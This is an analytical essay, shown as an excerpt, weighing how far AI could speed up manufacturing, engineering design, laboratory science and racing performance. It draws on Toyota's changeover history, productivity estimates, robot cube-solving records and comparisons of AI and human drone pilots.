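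Trietsch (1992), in *Some Notes on the Application of Single Minute Exchange of Die (SMED)*, retells, partly from memory, the story of how Toyota shortened its die changes. In 1969 Toyota learned that Volkswagen needed only two hours for die changes that took Toyota four. Shingo and the press operators cut the time to an hour and a half in several months, mainly by doing preparation while the press ran. Toyota then asked for three minutes, and they achieved that in three more months with a fairly modest investment in equipment for setting up the next die outside the press.

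Isao Kato, who arranged most of Shingo's visits to Toyota, disputes this. In an interview published by the Lean Enterprise Institute, he says Toyota's own staff had been shortening changeovers since the late 1940s, and that the average was 15 minutes by 1962 and three minutes by 1971. Kato recalls Shingo joining only one such workshop, in 1969, which cut the changeover on a forging press from an hour and forty minutes to about forty minutes. In both accounts Toyota went from hours to minutes, so most of the changeover time was avoidable. But this took less than about a year in Trietsch's version and more than two decades in Kato's, which gives less reason to expect that an AI could reorganise industry quickly.

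The three minutes are only part of the job. Moon (2013) notes in *Reduction of Setup Time* that Toyota's times cover only the internal work, and that the external work still takes half an hour to an hour. People still do the external work, but the press no longer has to stop for it.

Shorter changeovers also change how much a factory should make at once. A standard formula for the cheapest lot size is

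Q = √(2DK/h)

where D is yearly demand, K is the cost of one changeover and h is the cost of storing one item for a year. Because of the square root, cutting the changeover from four hours to an hour and a half reduces the best lot only to 61 per cent of its old size, as Trietsch calculates, if cost is proportional to time. Cutting it to three minutes reduces the lot to 11 per cent. Toyota went lower still, because the presses now had time to spare. The binding constraint on small lots had become the number of changeovers that workers could prepare while the presses ran.

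It is debatable how much of this improvement came from process and how much from hardware, though neither made the press stamp faster. Maintenance World (2013) puts the exchange of parts at about 5 per cent of a typical changeover and calls the rest procedure, so quick-release dies could save very little. *An assessment of the role of design in the improvement of changeover* (1996) argues that this emphasis on organisation has led firms to overlook better equipment. Moon's examples partly support the second view. Adjustments take 50 to 70 per cent of the internal time, and a firm can eliminate some of them by changing its tools so that all the dies are the same height.

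### People found these gains without AI

Manufacturers have made large productivity gains without AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Manufacturing Innovation* reports that Toyota and Nissan appear to have matched or passed American productivity by the late 1960s, although they made far fewer cars. Womack and Jones watched plants in North America and Europe double their productivity on a product in a single day by rearranging the work. They chose outstanding firms, so their cases show what is possible, not what a typical firm would gain.

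They also say that, fifty years after the discovery of a better method, most of the world's work still went through departments in batches. They say this is because batches seem like common sense, people's careers depend on their departments, and accountants want expensive machines kept busy. Companies can also have reasons to withhold information from each other. When the jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney traced its supply of metal, it found that the first ingot weighed ten times as much as the finished parts, so 90 per cent of the very expensive metal became scrap. The four firms in the chain had never fully explained their work to one another, partly because each feared that the others would use the information to bargain harder.

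A better scheduling program would not have removed that fear. An AI would have a clearer advantage where there are too many possible plans for people to check, as in the workshop with ten jobs, or where attention is scarce. Shingo could visit only one factory at a time, while copies of an AI could watch every press in a country. Both advantages are plausible, but Toyota's history is not evidence for them.

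### Forethought's tenfold estimate

Some researchers expect AI to do much more than repeat what Toyota did. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), published for the research group Forethought, estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just carry a phone, and an AI would advise each of them in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar get their estimate by multiplying three factors, and they call their work a "rough research note".

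| Factor | Their estimate | A more cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 12, which they round to 10 | 2.6 |

The cautious column uses the low end of their own evidence for the first two factors and assumes that nobody changes jobs.

They first cite pay as evidence of the gap between average and excellent workers, noting that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. Pay is a poor measure of productivity because employers also pay more in expensive cities, for dangerous work and for night shifts. International pay gaps are even less informative, because a bricklayer who moves to a rich country may earn several times as much for laying bricks at the same speed.

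Their other evidence is better, because it compares the output of workers doing the same job. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average, so a worker three standard deviations above would produce 1.6 times. Another study implies 1.9 times at three standard deviations. If performance follows a normal distribution, as they assume, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Advice might teach everyone else that worker's methods, but not the same strength or dexterity. On an assembly line that moves at a fixed speed, a faster worker would have to wait for the next car.

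The estimate for firms uses a similar calculation. Davidson and Hadshar find that firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. They use two standard deviations rather than three because AI could not quickly improve a firm's equipment. This correction is sensible but probably too small, since firms two standard deviations up may also owe part of their lead to better machines. Others may have a better location, which AI can't give every firm. A brand that lets a firm charge more can also look like productivity when statisticians measure output in money. The first two factors also overlap, because firms do well partly by hiring and training good workers.

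The third factor is an assumed doubling of the number of manual workers, as office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work. This has little to do with planning, and without it the estimate falls to sixfold. Davidson and Hadshar also allow for AI-directed workers becoming better than the best people today, which would raise the estimate again.

The multiplication has no factor for machines. The same machines running at the same speed could produce ten times as much only if they now did useful work less than a tenth of the time. Some machines are close to that level. A workshop that opens 40 hours a week and keeps its machines busy for 60 per cent of them uses 24 of the week's 168 hours, so running day and night could in principle raise its output sevenfold. But a steel mill or an oil refinery usually runs day and night already, and a workshop that made seven times as many parts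 would need about seven times as much steel. Tenfold growth across the economy would therefore require many new factories and machines. AI-directed workers could build them, but the increase would then depend on how fast they did so. The drinks can example doesn't support the estimate either, because getting a can to the shop in a month instead of 319 days would not produce any more cans.

### Slack that people keep on purpose

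Anyone who thinks machines set the limit can accept all of this and still object that there is only so much slack to remove. Davidson and Hadshar themselves call the gain from directing human workers one-time. Trietsch warns that each further cut in changeover time may cost more than the one before.

People also keep a good deal of slack on purpose. If a fire station's only engine were out on calls 90 per cent of the time, the next caller would, by the queueing formula, wait nine times the length of an average call. The town therefore pays for an engine that sits idle much of the time so that it is free when someone calls. Builders leave spare days in a schedule for bad weather, and factories keep stocks of parts in case a supplier is late. The Asian Productivity Organization's *Untold Essence of the Toyota Production System* (2023) describes Toyota's method as turning every segment of production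 into part of a critical path. With so little stock between steps, a delay at one step soon holds up all the others, and the method works well only under conditions such as short lead times, cheap changeovers and workers with several skills.

Some waiting saves money. Womack and Jones complain that a 350-mile journey to Holland, Michigan, took seven hours through an airline's hub, including an hour of taxiing and an hour in the terminal. A direct charter flight would have taken two hours door to door but, by their own account, was absurdly expensive. Customers may even like to wait. In an account published by the Lean Enterprise Institute, a bicycle maker found that buyers who could have a custom bike within two days suspected that the firm had no other orders or had taken the bike from stock. The firm therefore added two weeks to the wait.

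Supporters of this view reply that the size of most reserves depends on how uncertain people are, so better information would let them keep less. If a factory knows when a bearing will fail, it can order a new one in time instead of keeping a spare. The queueing model gives a rough estimate of the gain. With random job lengths, a machine at 80 per cent utilisation has an average wait of four service times. If an AI could make every job take the same time, the factory could halve that wait, or keep it at four and run the machine at 89 per cent, which is 11 per cent more output. To gain more, the factory would also have to control when jobs arrive, which it can often do by booking deliveries. A fire station can't control when fires start, so it would still need an engine standing idle.

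## The view that AI will design better machines, and the need to test them

A factory that has eliminated every avoidable delay can go faster only with better machines. Designing machines is largely intellectual work, so an AI that did it much better than people could reduce the minimum time a task takes. On this view, the limit set by current machines lasts only until someone designs better ones.

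Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI to vastly surpass people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins its argument with the speed of thought. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, an AI could think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a week of design work in about a minute.

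They add that "even small intellectual advantages can translate into large practical advantages", and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But the conquistadors arrived with ships, steel and gunpowder that other people had spent centuries developing. Their success shows that better machines are valuable, but it is little evidence of how quickly a clever newcomer could make them.

How much a new design can gain depends on how far present machines are from what physics allows. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate this for computing. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. They assume ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so chips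 could in principle become three million times as efficient. Only a 200-fold improvement seems possible with the present kind of chip, and the rest would need new technology. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

Few machines have that much room for improvement. A large industrial electric motor already turns more than 90 per cent of its electricity into motion, so no design could raise its efficiency by more than about 11 per cent. A better design might still start and stop much faster. Each property of a machine has its own limit, so an estimate for chips can't be applied to cranes.

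### The Rubik's cube

Robots that solve the Rubik's cube show how much better hardware can help when the software is already close to perfect. Mathematicians proved in 2010 that no scramble needs more than 20 turns, counting a half turn as one, and most need 17 or 18. Free software finds solutions nearly that short almost at once. Even so, the record time for a robot has fallen by a factor of 40 since 2014.

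| Year | Builders | Time (seconds) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | David Gilday and Mike Dobson | 3.253 | Lego parts and a smartphone |
| 2018 | Ben Katz and Jared Di Carlo, MIT | 0.38 | Faster motors and better control |
| 2024 | Mitsubishi Electric | 0.305 | Motors suited to turning a cube |
| 2025 | Four students at Purdue University | 0.103 | Faster cameras, overlapping turns, a stronger cube |
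| 2026 | Mitsubishi Electric | 0.081 | Lighter-moving motors, closely synchronised with the cameras |

Guinness World Records' *Fastest robot to solve a puzzle cube* dates the latest record to 26 November 2026. Xuanyi Geng set the human record of 2.51 seconds in Guangzhou the month before, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*. The robot is 31 times as fast, even though its time includes looking at the cube, which people may do before their timer starts.

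Most of that lead comes from the machine. Mitsubishi's robot makes a quarter turn in 0.004 seconds, according to OneInchPunch's *Mitsubishi Electric Takes Back the Robot Cube-Solving Record With 0.081 Seconds* (2026). People usually need 50 turns or more to solve a cube. If the robot copied a human solution of 50 quarter turns, it would finish in about 0.2 seconds, twelve times as fast as Geng. The robot that set the record announced in ARM (2014) also had a computer to work out its moves, but Geng would now beat it.

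Some improvements were easy to spot. Katz and Di Carlo watched videos of earlier robots and noticed that "the motors were not the fastest that could be used", Di Carlo recalls in MIT's *Solving a Rubik's Cube in record time*. The Verge's *How college students built the fastest Rubik's Cube-solving robot yet* describes how the Purdue students began with the cameras. They used low-resolution ones, read only a patch of 128 by 124 pixels, and sent the raw data directly to the program that identifies colours. Matthew Patrohay, one of the students, admits that this was slightly less reliable, but says that even 90 per cent would be good enough if it was fast. The students used an existing program to solve the cube.

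They also had to overlap the turns, starting one side before a neighbouring side had stopped, as human speed-cubers do. Their motors accelerated at up to 12 million degrees per second squared and braked at about 3 million to stop each side in the right place, so a quarter turn took at least 0.0087 seconds. Twenty in a row would take 0.17 seconds, well above the record of 0.103. A slight error in timing can destroy the cube, so the students printed a stronger internal structure in nylon and tightened it until it was hard to turn by hand.

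Patrohay thinks a cube made of a carbon-fibre composite could survive higher speeds and reduce the time further. Qué!'s *Un robot resuelve el cubo Rubik en 0,081 segundos* (2026) likewise gives the strength of the toy, rather than the algorithm, as the present limit. But the cube's strength isn't the only limit. Mitsubishi Electric reported a quarter turn of 0.009 seconds for its 2024 robot. Cutting that to 0.004 seconds could have reduced the 0.305-second record to 0.136 seconds at best, so the company must also have saved time in other ways, such as reading the cube faster or overlapping more turns.

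These records are good evidence that better design can remove an apparent hardware limit, but weaker evidence about AI, because people designed the robots. Purdue University's *Purdue ECE students shatter Guinness World Record for fastest puzzle cube-solving robot* (2025) says that four undergraduates beat Mitsubishi in less than a year. Patrohay says each earlier record-holder had concentrated on one new thing, so a human or AI designer who considered the whole machine at once might have reached 0.1 seconds years sooner. A cube robot is also unusually easy to improve, because it fits on a table, a test lasts a fraction of a second, and a failure ruins only a plastic toy.

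### Why smaller machines cycle faster

Another way to make a machine faster is to make it smaller. If an engineer halves every dimension of a robot arm and keeps the same materials, its mass falls to an eighth. The force that its parts can exert or withstand depends on their cross-section, so it falls only to a quarter. The arm then has twice as much force for its mass, so it can accelerate at twice the rate, and it has half as far to move.

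For an arm of length L, force is proportional to L² and mass to L³, so the acceleration a is proportional to L²/L³, or 1/L. The time an arm needs to cover a distance d from rest at a steady acceleration is

t = √(2d/a)

Since d is proportional to L and a to 1/L, t is proportional to √(L × L), which is L, so the half-size arm finishes each movement in half the time. By the same reasoning, a Rubik's cube half as wide and made of the same plastic could be turned in half the time without breaking.

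Robot makers and biologists both see versions of this effect. Agility Robotics, which builds humanoid robots, explains that larger robots need gearing more because large machines are proportionally weaker than small ones. *Running hopping and trotting tuning step frequency* reports that the natural bouncing frequency of an animal's body falls as its mass rises, both across species and as humans grow. Running and trotting animals take steps at about that frequency. Being big also has advantages, as the study found that larger animals lose less energy with each bounce.

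In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applies the scaling argument to minds. He imagines a future economy of "ems", software copies of human brains that can run at different speeds. A human-sized body would feel unbearably slow to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. The body it could control naturally would be about a thousandth of human height, or a millimetre or two.

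Small machines don't travel any faster, however. The half-size arm covers half the distance in half the time, and it carries only an eighth of the load. Eight such arms weigh as much as the original and together can move twice as much material in an hour, but only half as far. That suits a factory placing tiny components on circuit boards, where the distances can shrink with the machine. It doesn't help with a roof beam, or with a load of gravel that has to go 50 kilometres. Hanson expects travel across a city to seem so slow to fast ems that they would make most things locally.

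### The cycle of design, building and testing

The main objection to this view is that someone has to build and test a new design. According to IoT World Today's *Mitsubishi Robot Sets Guinness Record for Solving Rubik's Cube*, the cube jammed on Mitsubishi's first official attempt in 2024, even though the team had practised. The second attempt worked, and a jammed cube was easy to replace, but a failed prototype of a ship's engine could delay a project by a year.

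Suppose an engineering firm develops a new pump in ten cycles. Each cycle takes one week of design, four weeks of building and three of testing, and the results of each test guide the next design.

| Change | Cycles | Weeks per cycle | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Instant design | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| Instant design, with simulation replacing seven cycles | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Instant design that works first time | 1 | 7 | 7 |

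An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people but designs the same way saves only ten weeks, while one that learns more from each test, or predicts more of the results, can save 59 weeks. The quality of the designs matters far more than how fast they are produced, so the speed of transistors is a poor guide to how soon a better pump would arrive.

The project takes 21 weeks only if the simulation is accurate. If engineers spent 30 weeks measuring real pumps to make it accurate, the project would take 51 weeks, although the next pump could reuse the simulation. Simulations tend to work best where people know the physics well and can measure the important quantities. For example, AI pilots trained largely in simulation can already race real drones. Simulations are less reliable for wear, cracking and corrosion, which can depend on tiny flaws in a particular piece of metal.

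More equipment can also save time. A firm with ten workshops could build and test ten pumps at once in seven weeks, but no design could benefit from the results of another. Two rounds of five would take fourteen weeks and let the firm use the first round's results to improve the second round's designs. An AI could make good use of parallel testing because it could produce and compare hundreds of designs at almost no cost, though the firm would still have to pay for the workshops.

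In a few cases an AI's first design may be good enough. In June 2024 LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, test-fired a small rocket engine that its software, Noyron, had designed. The company said that manufacturing began less than two weeks after the final specification, and that the engine, printed in copper, worked in its first tests. But engineers had written the physical rules that Noyron applies, so the software benefited from decades of work on earlier engines. A short firing also can't show how many flights an engine would survive.

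### What happens when laboratories test AI's designs

Biology has produced some of the clearest recent figures because a laboratory can test many designs at once. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed proteins intended to bind to particular targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11 per cent of the designs bound.

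An engineer who could test only one design at a time would need about nine attempts, on average, to find one that worked. A laboratory can avoid most of that wait. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is

1 − 0.89ⁿ

The chance that at least one design works is about 90 per cent with 20 designs and about 99 per cent with 40. A low success rate therefore adds little time when tests are cheap and can run side by side. But nobody could develop a bridge or an aircraft by building 40 versions to find one that works.

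Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, that it had begun the final stage of testing for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Trials for this disease commonly follow each patient for about a year, because lung function declines slowly and doctors need time to see whether a drug has slowed the decline. Much of the remaining time is spent recruiting patients, analysing results and waiting for regulators. Better organisation could shorten those steps, but designing drugs faster would not shorten them or the follow-up period.

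Automated laboratories can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a robotic laboratory that makes semiconductor nanocrystals in a continuous flow of chemicals. In earlier versions, the equipment sat idle while each reaction finished, which could take up to an hour. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a measurement every half second, so it collects at least ten times as much data in the same period. The reactions are no quicker, so the gain comes from using the time that the earlier laboratories spent idle, even though they were already automated.

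Most scientists don't have such equipment, and AI may be giving them ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

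The survey records scientists' impressions. A longer list of ideas does no harm in itself, and if AI also helps a laboratory choose the best ideas to test, the laboratory could make discoveries faster even as its backlog grows. But a laboratory that can run 50 experiments a year will still run 50 when it has 500 hypotheses.

### How much existing data can show

How many experiments an AI would need depends partly on how much it could learn from existing data. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky took the extreme position that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

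Considering a theory is much easier than confirming it. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are roughly one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to record. A superintelligence might list both theories and even prefer the right one for its elegance, but it would need better measurements to be sure. Designers often face the same problem. They may have five plausible explanations for why a bearing fails and no data to distinguish between them.

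Even complete knowledge of the laws of physics would leave out many facts that a designer needs, such as which proteins a human liver cell contains or how much clay lies under a particular building site. Someone has to observe or measure these. But the number of experiments people have needed is a poor guide to how many an AI would need, since people overlook patterns in the data they already have.

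Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much a task gains from a little more intelligence when other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists the speed of the outside world and the supply of data among the inputs that can run short. Like Kelly, he gives living cells and particle accelerators as examples, and adds that some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

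Amodei nevertheless expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. One of his reasons is that important discoveries can go unused for decades. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realise it could be a general tool for editing genes. Cleverer researchers might have seen this sooner, but part of the delay was unavoidable at the time, because biologists still had to find out by experiment how the system cuts DNA.

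He also expects AI to find ways around the slow steps, for instance by replacing experiments on animals with tests on cells. Clinical trials could become shorter too, he argues, because many are slow only because the drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each half of a trial supports this:

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Here d is the average improvement from the drug and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If the improvement is a quarter of the standard deviation, each group needs about 256 patients. If a better drug doubles the improvement, each group needs only 64, and the trial can recruit them much sooner. Doctors would still have to follow each patient long enough to see the benefit and any delayed harm.

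Amodei's tenfold estimate is hard to reach for a single line of research. By Amdahl's law, a project can become ten times faster only if at least 90 per cent of its original time is cut. In the pump example, the project would be 3.8 times faster if design were instant but three cycles were still needed, and it would be ten times faster only if the first design worked. The estimate is easier to reach for biology as a whole, because thousands of projects can run at once and AI could direct more of them if there were enough laboratories.

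Success rates give a rough measure of how far existing data can replace new experiments. A protein with a random sequence would almost never bind to a chosen target, so an 11 per cent success rate means that the models had learned a great deal from earlier research. The other 89 per cent of the designs failed, and researchers needed laboratory tests to identify them.

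## Racing: how close skilled humans come to a machine's limit

Racing shows more clearly than most tasks how much a machine's performance can improve with better control. A human and an AI can race the same model of car or drone on the same track, their times can be compared directly, and the best humans have spent years learning to go as fast as possible. AI drones have beaten human champions, though often by less than it appears from the headline times. In full-size racing cars, the best human drivers have stayed slightly ahead of AI.

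### What limits a lap

A car can take a bend only as fast as its tyres can pull it sideways. Following a curve of radius r at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Without help from the air, the tyres can supply at most μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. Setting the two equal gives the highest cornering speed:

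v = √(μgr)

With μ = 1, the speed limit for a bend with a radius of 50 metres is 22 m/s, or 80 km/h. Racing cars can go faster because their wings press them onto the track. Hoffmann and colleagues recorded accelerations of around 20 m/s² in the Munich team's car, which would allow 114 km/h round the same bend.

Cornering speed varies with the square root of grip, so a driver who uses only 90 per cent of the available grip still takes the bend at about 95 per cent of the maximum speed. A small difference in lap time can therefore reflect a larger difference in how much of the grip two drivers use.

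On the straights, the engine sets the limit. Power is force multiplied by speed, so at full power the force falls as the car speeds up. Ignoring air resistance, a hypothetical 800 kg car with a 400 kW engine could accelerate at 14 m/s² at a speed of 35 m/s, but at only 7 m/s² at 70 m/s. Braking depends mostly on the tyres again, because a racing car's brakes are usually strong enough to lock the wheels.

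A drone has no tyres. It turns by tilting, so that its propellers push it sideways as well as up. If its greatest thrust is k times its weight, and it has to hold itself up while turning, Pythagoras' theorem gives the greatest sideways acceleration as

a = g × √(k² − 1)

A racing drone with k = 6.5 can accelerate at about 6.4 g. Without air resistance, it could turn in a circle with a radius of just over six metres at 20 m/s.

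### Computing the fastest path

For a given line around a track, a computer can find the fastest speed at every point in three steps. It works out the highest speed that each part of the curve allows. Then it moves forwards along the track to see how quickly the car can accelerate out of each bend, and backwards to see how early the car has to brake for the next one. The lowest of the three speeds applies at each point. The lap time is the sum over all the short pieces of track, each with length Δs and speed v:

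T = Σ Δs/v

Small mistakes add up quickly. A car that brakes at 20 m/s² needs 100 metres to slow from 70 to 30 m/s. If the driver brakes ten metres too early, the car covers ten metres at 30 m/s that it could have covered at 70, and loses 0.19 seconds. Eight such mistakes in a lap would add 1.5 seconds, almost as much as Kvyat's lead over the AI in Abu Dhabi.

The line can vary too. A wider line through a bend allows a higher speed but is longer, and the best exit from one bend may leave the car badly placed for the next. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore let the computer choose the line and the speeds together. They treat the lap as an optimal control problem, finding the steering and acceleration that minimise T while obeying the car's equations of motion, its grip limits and the edges of the track. They solve it with a technique called collocation, which divides the lap into short pieces,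 treats the car's position and speed at each joint as unknowns, and requires that the car be physically able to get from each joint to the next.

The Munich team's grip limits describe a car that has settled into a turn, and leave out brief effects such as the shift in weight when a driver accelerates for a moment between two bends. The team added speed caps by hand where these effects destabilized the car.

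Many of the best drone systems use reinforcement learning instead of computing a path in advance. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward for progress along the track, and gradually adjusts itself to increase that reward.

### A champion and an AI with identical drones

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced an AI of this kind against Marvin Schaepper, the five-time Swiss national drone racing champion. Both used identical 220-gram drones on a 75-metre indoor circuit with seven gates. Each first flew alone against the clock, and these are their best times. In a flying lap, the drone is already at speed when timing starts.

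| | AI (seconds) | Champion (seconds) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laps, including the start | 16.065 | 17.109 | 6.1% |
| First lap | 5.540 | 6.627 | 16.4% |
| Flying lap | 5.10 | 5.19 | 1.7% |

The AI's lead over three laps came almost entirely from the start. If we subtract the first lap from the three-lap total, the AI took 10.53 seconds for the other two laps and Schaepper took 10.48. This comparison is rough, because a pilot's best first lap and best total may come from different attempts, but it fits the tiny difference in flying laps.

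The two also started differently. The AI began from a steady hover, while Schaepper preferred to take off from a stand so he didn't have to hover during the countdown. Already being in the air may have saved the AI some time. Faster reactions probably don't explain the difference, because the researchers made the AI wait a random 0.05 to 0.25 seconds after the signal to match a human's reaction time.

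The AI also had much better information. Forty-two cameras around the arena tracked every drone up to 400 times a second, and a desktop computer used the data to work out the commands. Schaepper had only the view from his drone's camera. Although the drones were the same, some of the 1.7 per cent difference may be due to the cameras rather than better flying.

In simulated races, the AI averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, and versions trained only for speed, which ignored the other drones, averaged 4.93. If the difference is as small with real drones, Schaepper's best lap was within about 2 or 3 per cent of the fastest that this training method can produce, though a different method might produce a faster one.

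The margin was similar several years earlier. In 2022, Swift, a system from the University of Zurich, became the first AI drone to beat champion-level pilots head to head, and its makers published the results in 2023. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) calculated from recordings of those flights that the best lap was 5.11 seconds for Swift and 5.19 for a human. The circuit layout was the same as in the 2026 tests. If both sides were already close to the limit, we would expect the margin to change little, but Swift used a different drone, so the agreement could be partly a coincidence.

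### Racing with onboard sensors

Bosello and colleagues tested an AI drone that had to rely on its own sensors. They gave the human pilots drones with lead-filled copies of the AI's computer and camera, so that all the drones had the same weight and balance. The fastest human pilot was Minchan Kim, a world champion.

The AI averaged 4.65 seconds a lap and Kim averaged 4.71 in an arena with tracking cameras, which the AI did not use in this test. But one of Kim's 196 laps took 15.75 seconds, and without it Kim's average would also be 4.65. Kim's best lap took 3.84 seconds, against 4.40 for the AI. The AI flew just six laps, each on a fresh battery, while Kim flew nearly seven laps on each battery. A full battery gives a drone more thrust, so the fresh batteries probably helped the AI.

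In a hangar without tracking cameras, the researchers could not use such precise measurements to tune the system. Kim was faster there on average, at 5.80 seconds to the AI's 6.02, but the AI was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds against Kim's 0.40.

Kim's best lap was 0.56 seconds faster than the AI's, even though the AI was following a path that a computer had calculated to be the fastest possible. The calculation assumed that the drone's maximum thrust was only 3.8 times its weight, although the researchers had measured about seven times on a test bench, so the path was the fastest for a much weaker drone. They chose the low figure to leave room for errors, and when they tried a higher one, the AI had trouble with a hairpin turn. Kim's lap proves that the real drone could go faster, and a better controller might use the rest of its thrust.

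In April 2025, an AI-controlled drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against human pilots and other AI systems, beating three human world champions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone, which used one camera and its motion sensors and did all its computing on board. It had to fly two laps through eleven gates. It won its first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and the fastest human time in the knockout races was 19.14 seconds.

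That difference of 13 per cent is probably not a good measure of skill. None of the AI's three human opponents has a finishing time in the results, and neither does the AI in the final. Human pilots who finished had less reason to hurry if their opponent had crashed. One took 23.06 seconds to win a race that the opposing AI didn't complete. The organisers also supplied the AI teams with a standard drone weighing 966 grams. Unless the human pilots flew drones with the same weight and power, some of the difference comes from the hardware.

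The win also didn't settle which side was better. A human pilot won the January 2026 final against an AI.

### From simulation to a real drone

In *sim-to-real transfer*, software learns a controller in simulation, and the controller is then used on a real machine. The main advantage is speed. Geles and colleagues trained their AI for 200 million steps in about 27 hours on one graphics card. The real drone receives 50 commands a second, so the same number of steps would take about 46 days of continuous flying. A crash in the simulator also does no damage.

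No simulator matches a real drone exactly. Propellers wear, batteries run down and the air around a fast-moving frame behaves unpredictably. Researchers therefore vary the simulated drone at random, so the AI must learn to fly many slightly different drones. Geles and colleagues varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10 per cent in either direction and mass by 5 per cent, and added delays of up to 0.04 seconds. The AI then flew the real drone without further training.

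The Delft team varied most properties by 40 or 50 per cent. On the drone's fastest lap, the measured forces differed substantially from the basic model, though mostly by less than 30 per cent. The simulator predicted real completion times well but crashes less well, because it didn't accurately reproduce errors in the drone's vision system. In real flights, violent turns also exceeded the accelerometer's range, which made its readings wildly wrong, and a loose camera cable spoiled up to 75 per cent of the images on one flight.

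A person who had flown the drone for a week, or an AI that could inspect its logs, might have found both faults. A simulator can include such faults only after someone has found them on the real drone.

### The price of speed

An AI that has to cope with a weak motor or a bad image must leave some margin, which makes it slower. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions and named each one after its best time. M23, which took about 23 seconds, completed 38 of its 43 flights. M17 completed five of its seven. Both crashes came from the accelerometer fault, and after the team corrected for it, M17 completed its three remaining flights.

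M17 is clearly the better choice for a race, but it might not be for delivering parcels. Suppose every crash takes ten minutes to repair and each version keeps crashing at its overall rate. M17 would then average 264 seconds per successful flight, including repairs, and M23 would average 105, so M23 would make two and a half times as many deliveries. If the fix had made M17 as reliable as M23, M17 would be faster than M23, but only by about 7 per cent, because repairs would take up most of the time for both.

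Racing against other drones adds the risk of collision. Geles and colleagues found that when four copies of an AI trained only for speed raced each other in simulation, there was an 85 per cent chance of a collision at the first gate, because they all chose the same line. Training against a wide variety of opponents cut the average crash rate from 78 to 23 per cent in simulated races with up to eight identical drones. In separate races between different kinds of AI, the same training made the average lap only 0.03 seconds slower. Even so, with eight drones on the track, the safer AI got through only 56 per cent of the race on average before a crash ended its run.

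The real races against Schaepper show how a small lead can grow. He had completed all ten of his solo flights without a crash. Against one AI drone, he completed an average of only 53 per cent of the distance before crashing, while the AI finished all five races. Against three AI drones at once, he averaged 58 per cent of the distance and they averaged 92 per cent. Schaepper said that falling behind early made him take more risks to catch up. Losing about a second at the start may therefore have caused many of his crashes, although he flew only nine races against AI.

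### Full-size racing cars

Real cars have been harder for AI than drones or video games. In 2022, Sony's researchers reported that their AI, Gran Turismo Sophy, had beaten some of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo. An AI can practise in the game it will race in, so it never has to move from a simulator to a real track. On a real track, tyres change as they warm up and wear down, and nobody knows the exact grip at every point.

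The Abu Dhabi league's cars have nevertheless improved quickly. The table compares the AI's laps with those of professional drivers.

| Occasion | Professional (seconds) | AI (seconds) | Gap (seconds) | Gap as a share of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yas Marina, 2024 | about 109 | about 119 | about 10 | 9% |
| Yas Marina, November 2025, Kvyat's race | 57.57 | 59.15 | 1.58 | 2.7% |
| Yas Marina, later the same day | 57.57 | 58.18 | 0.61 | 1.1% |
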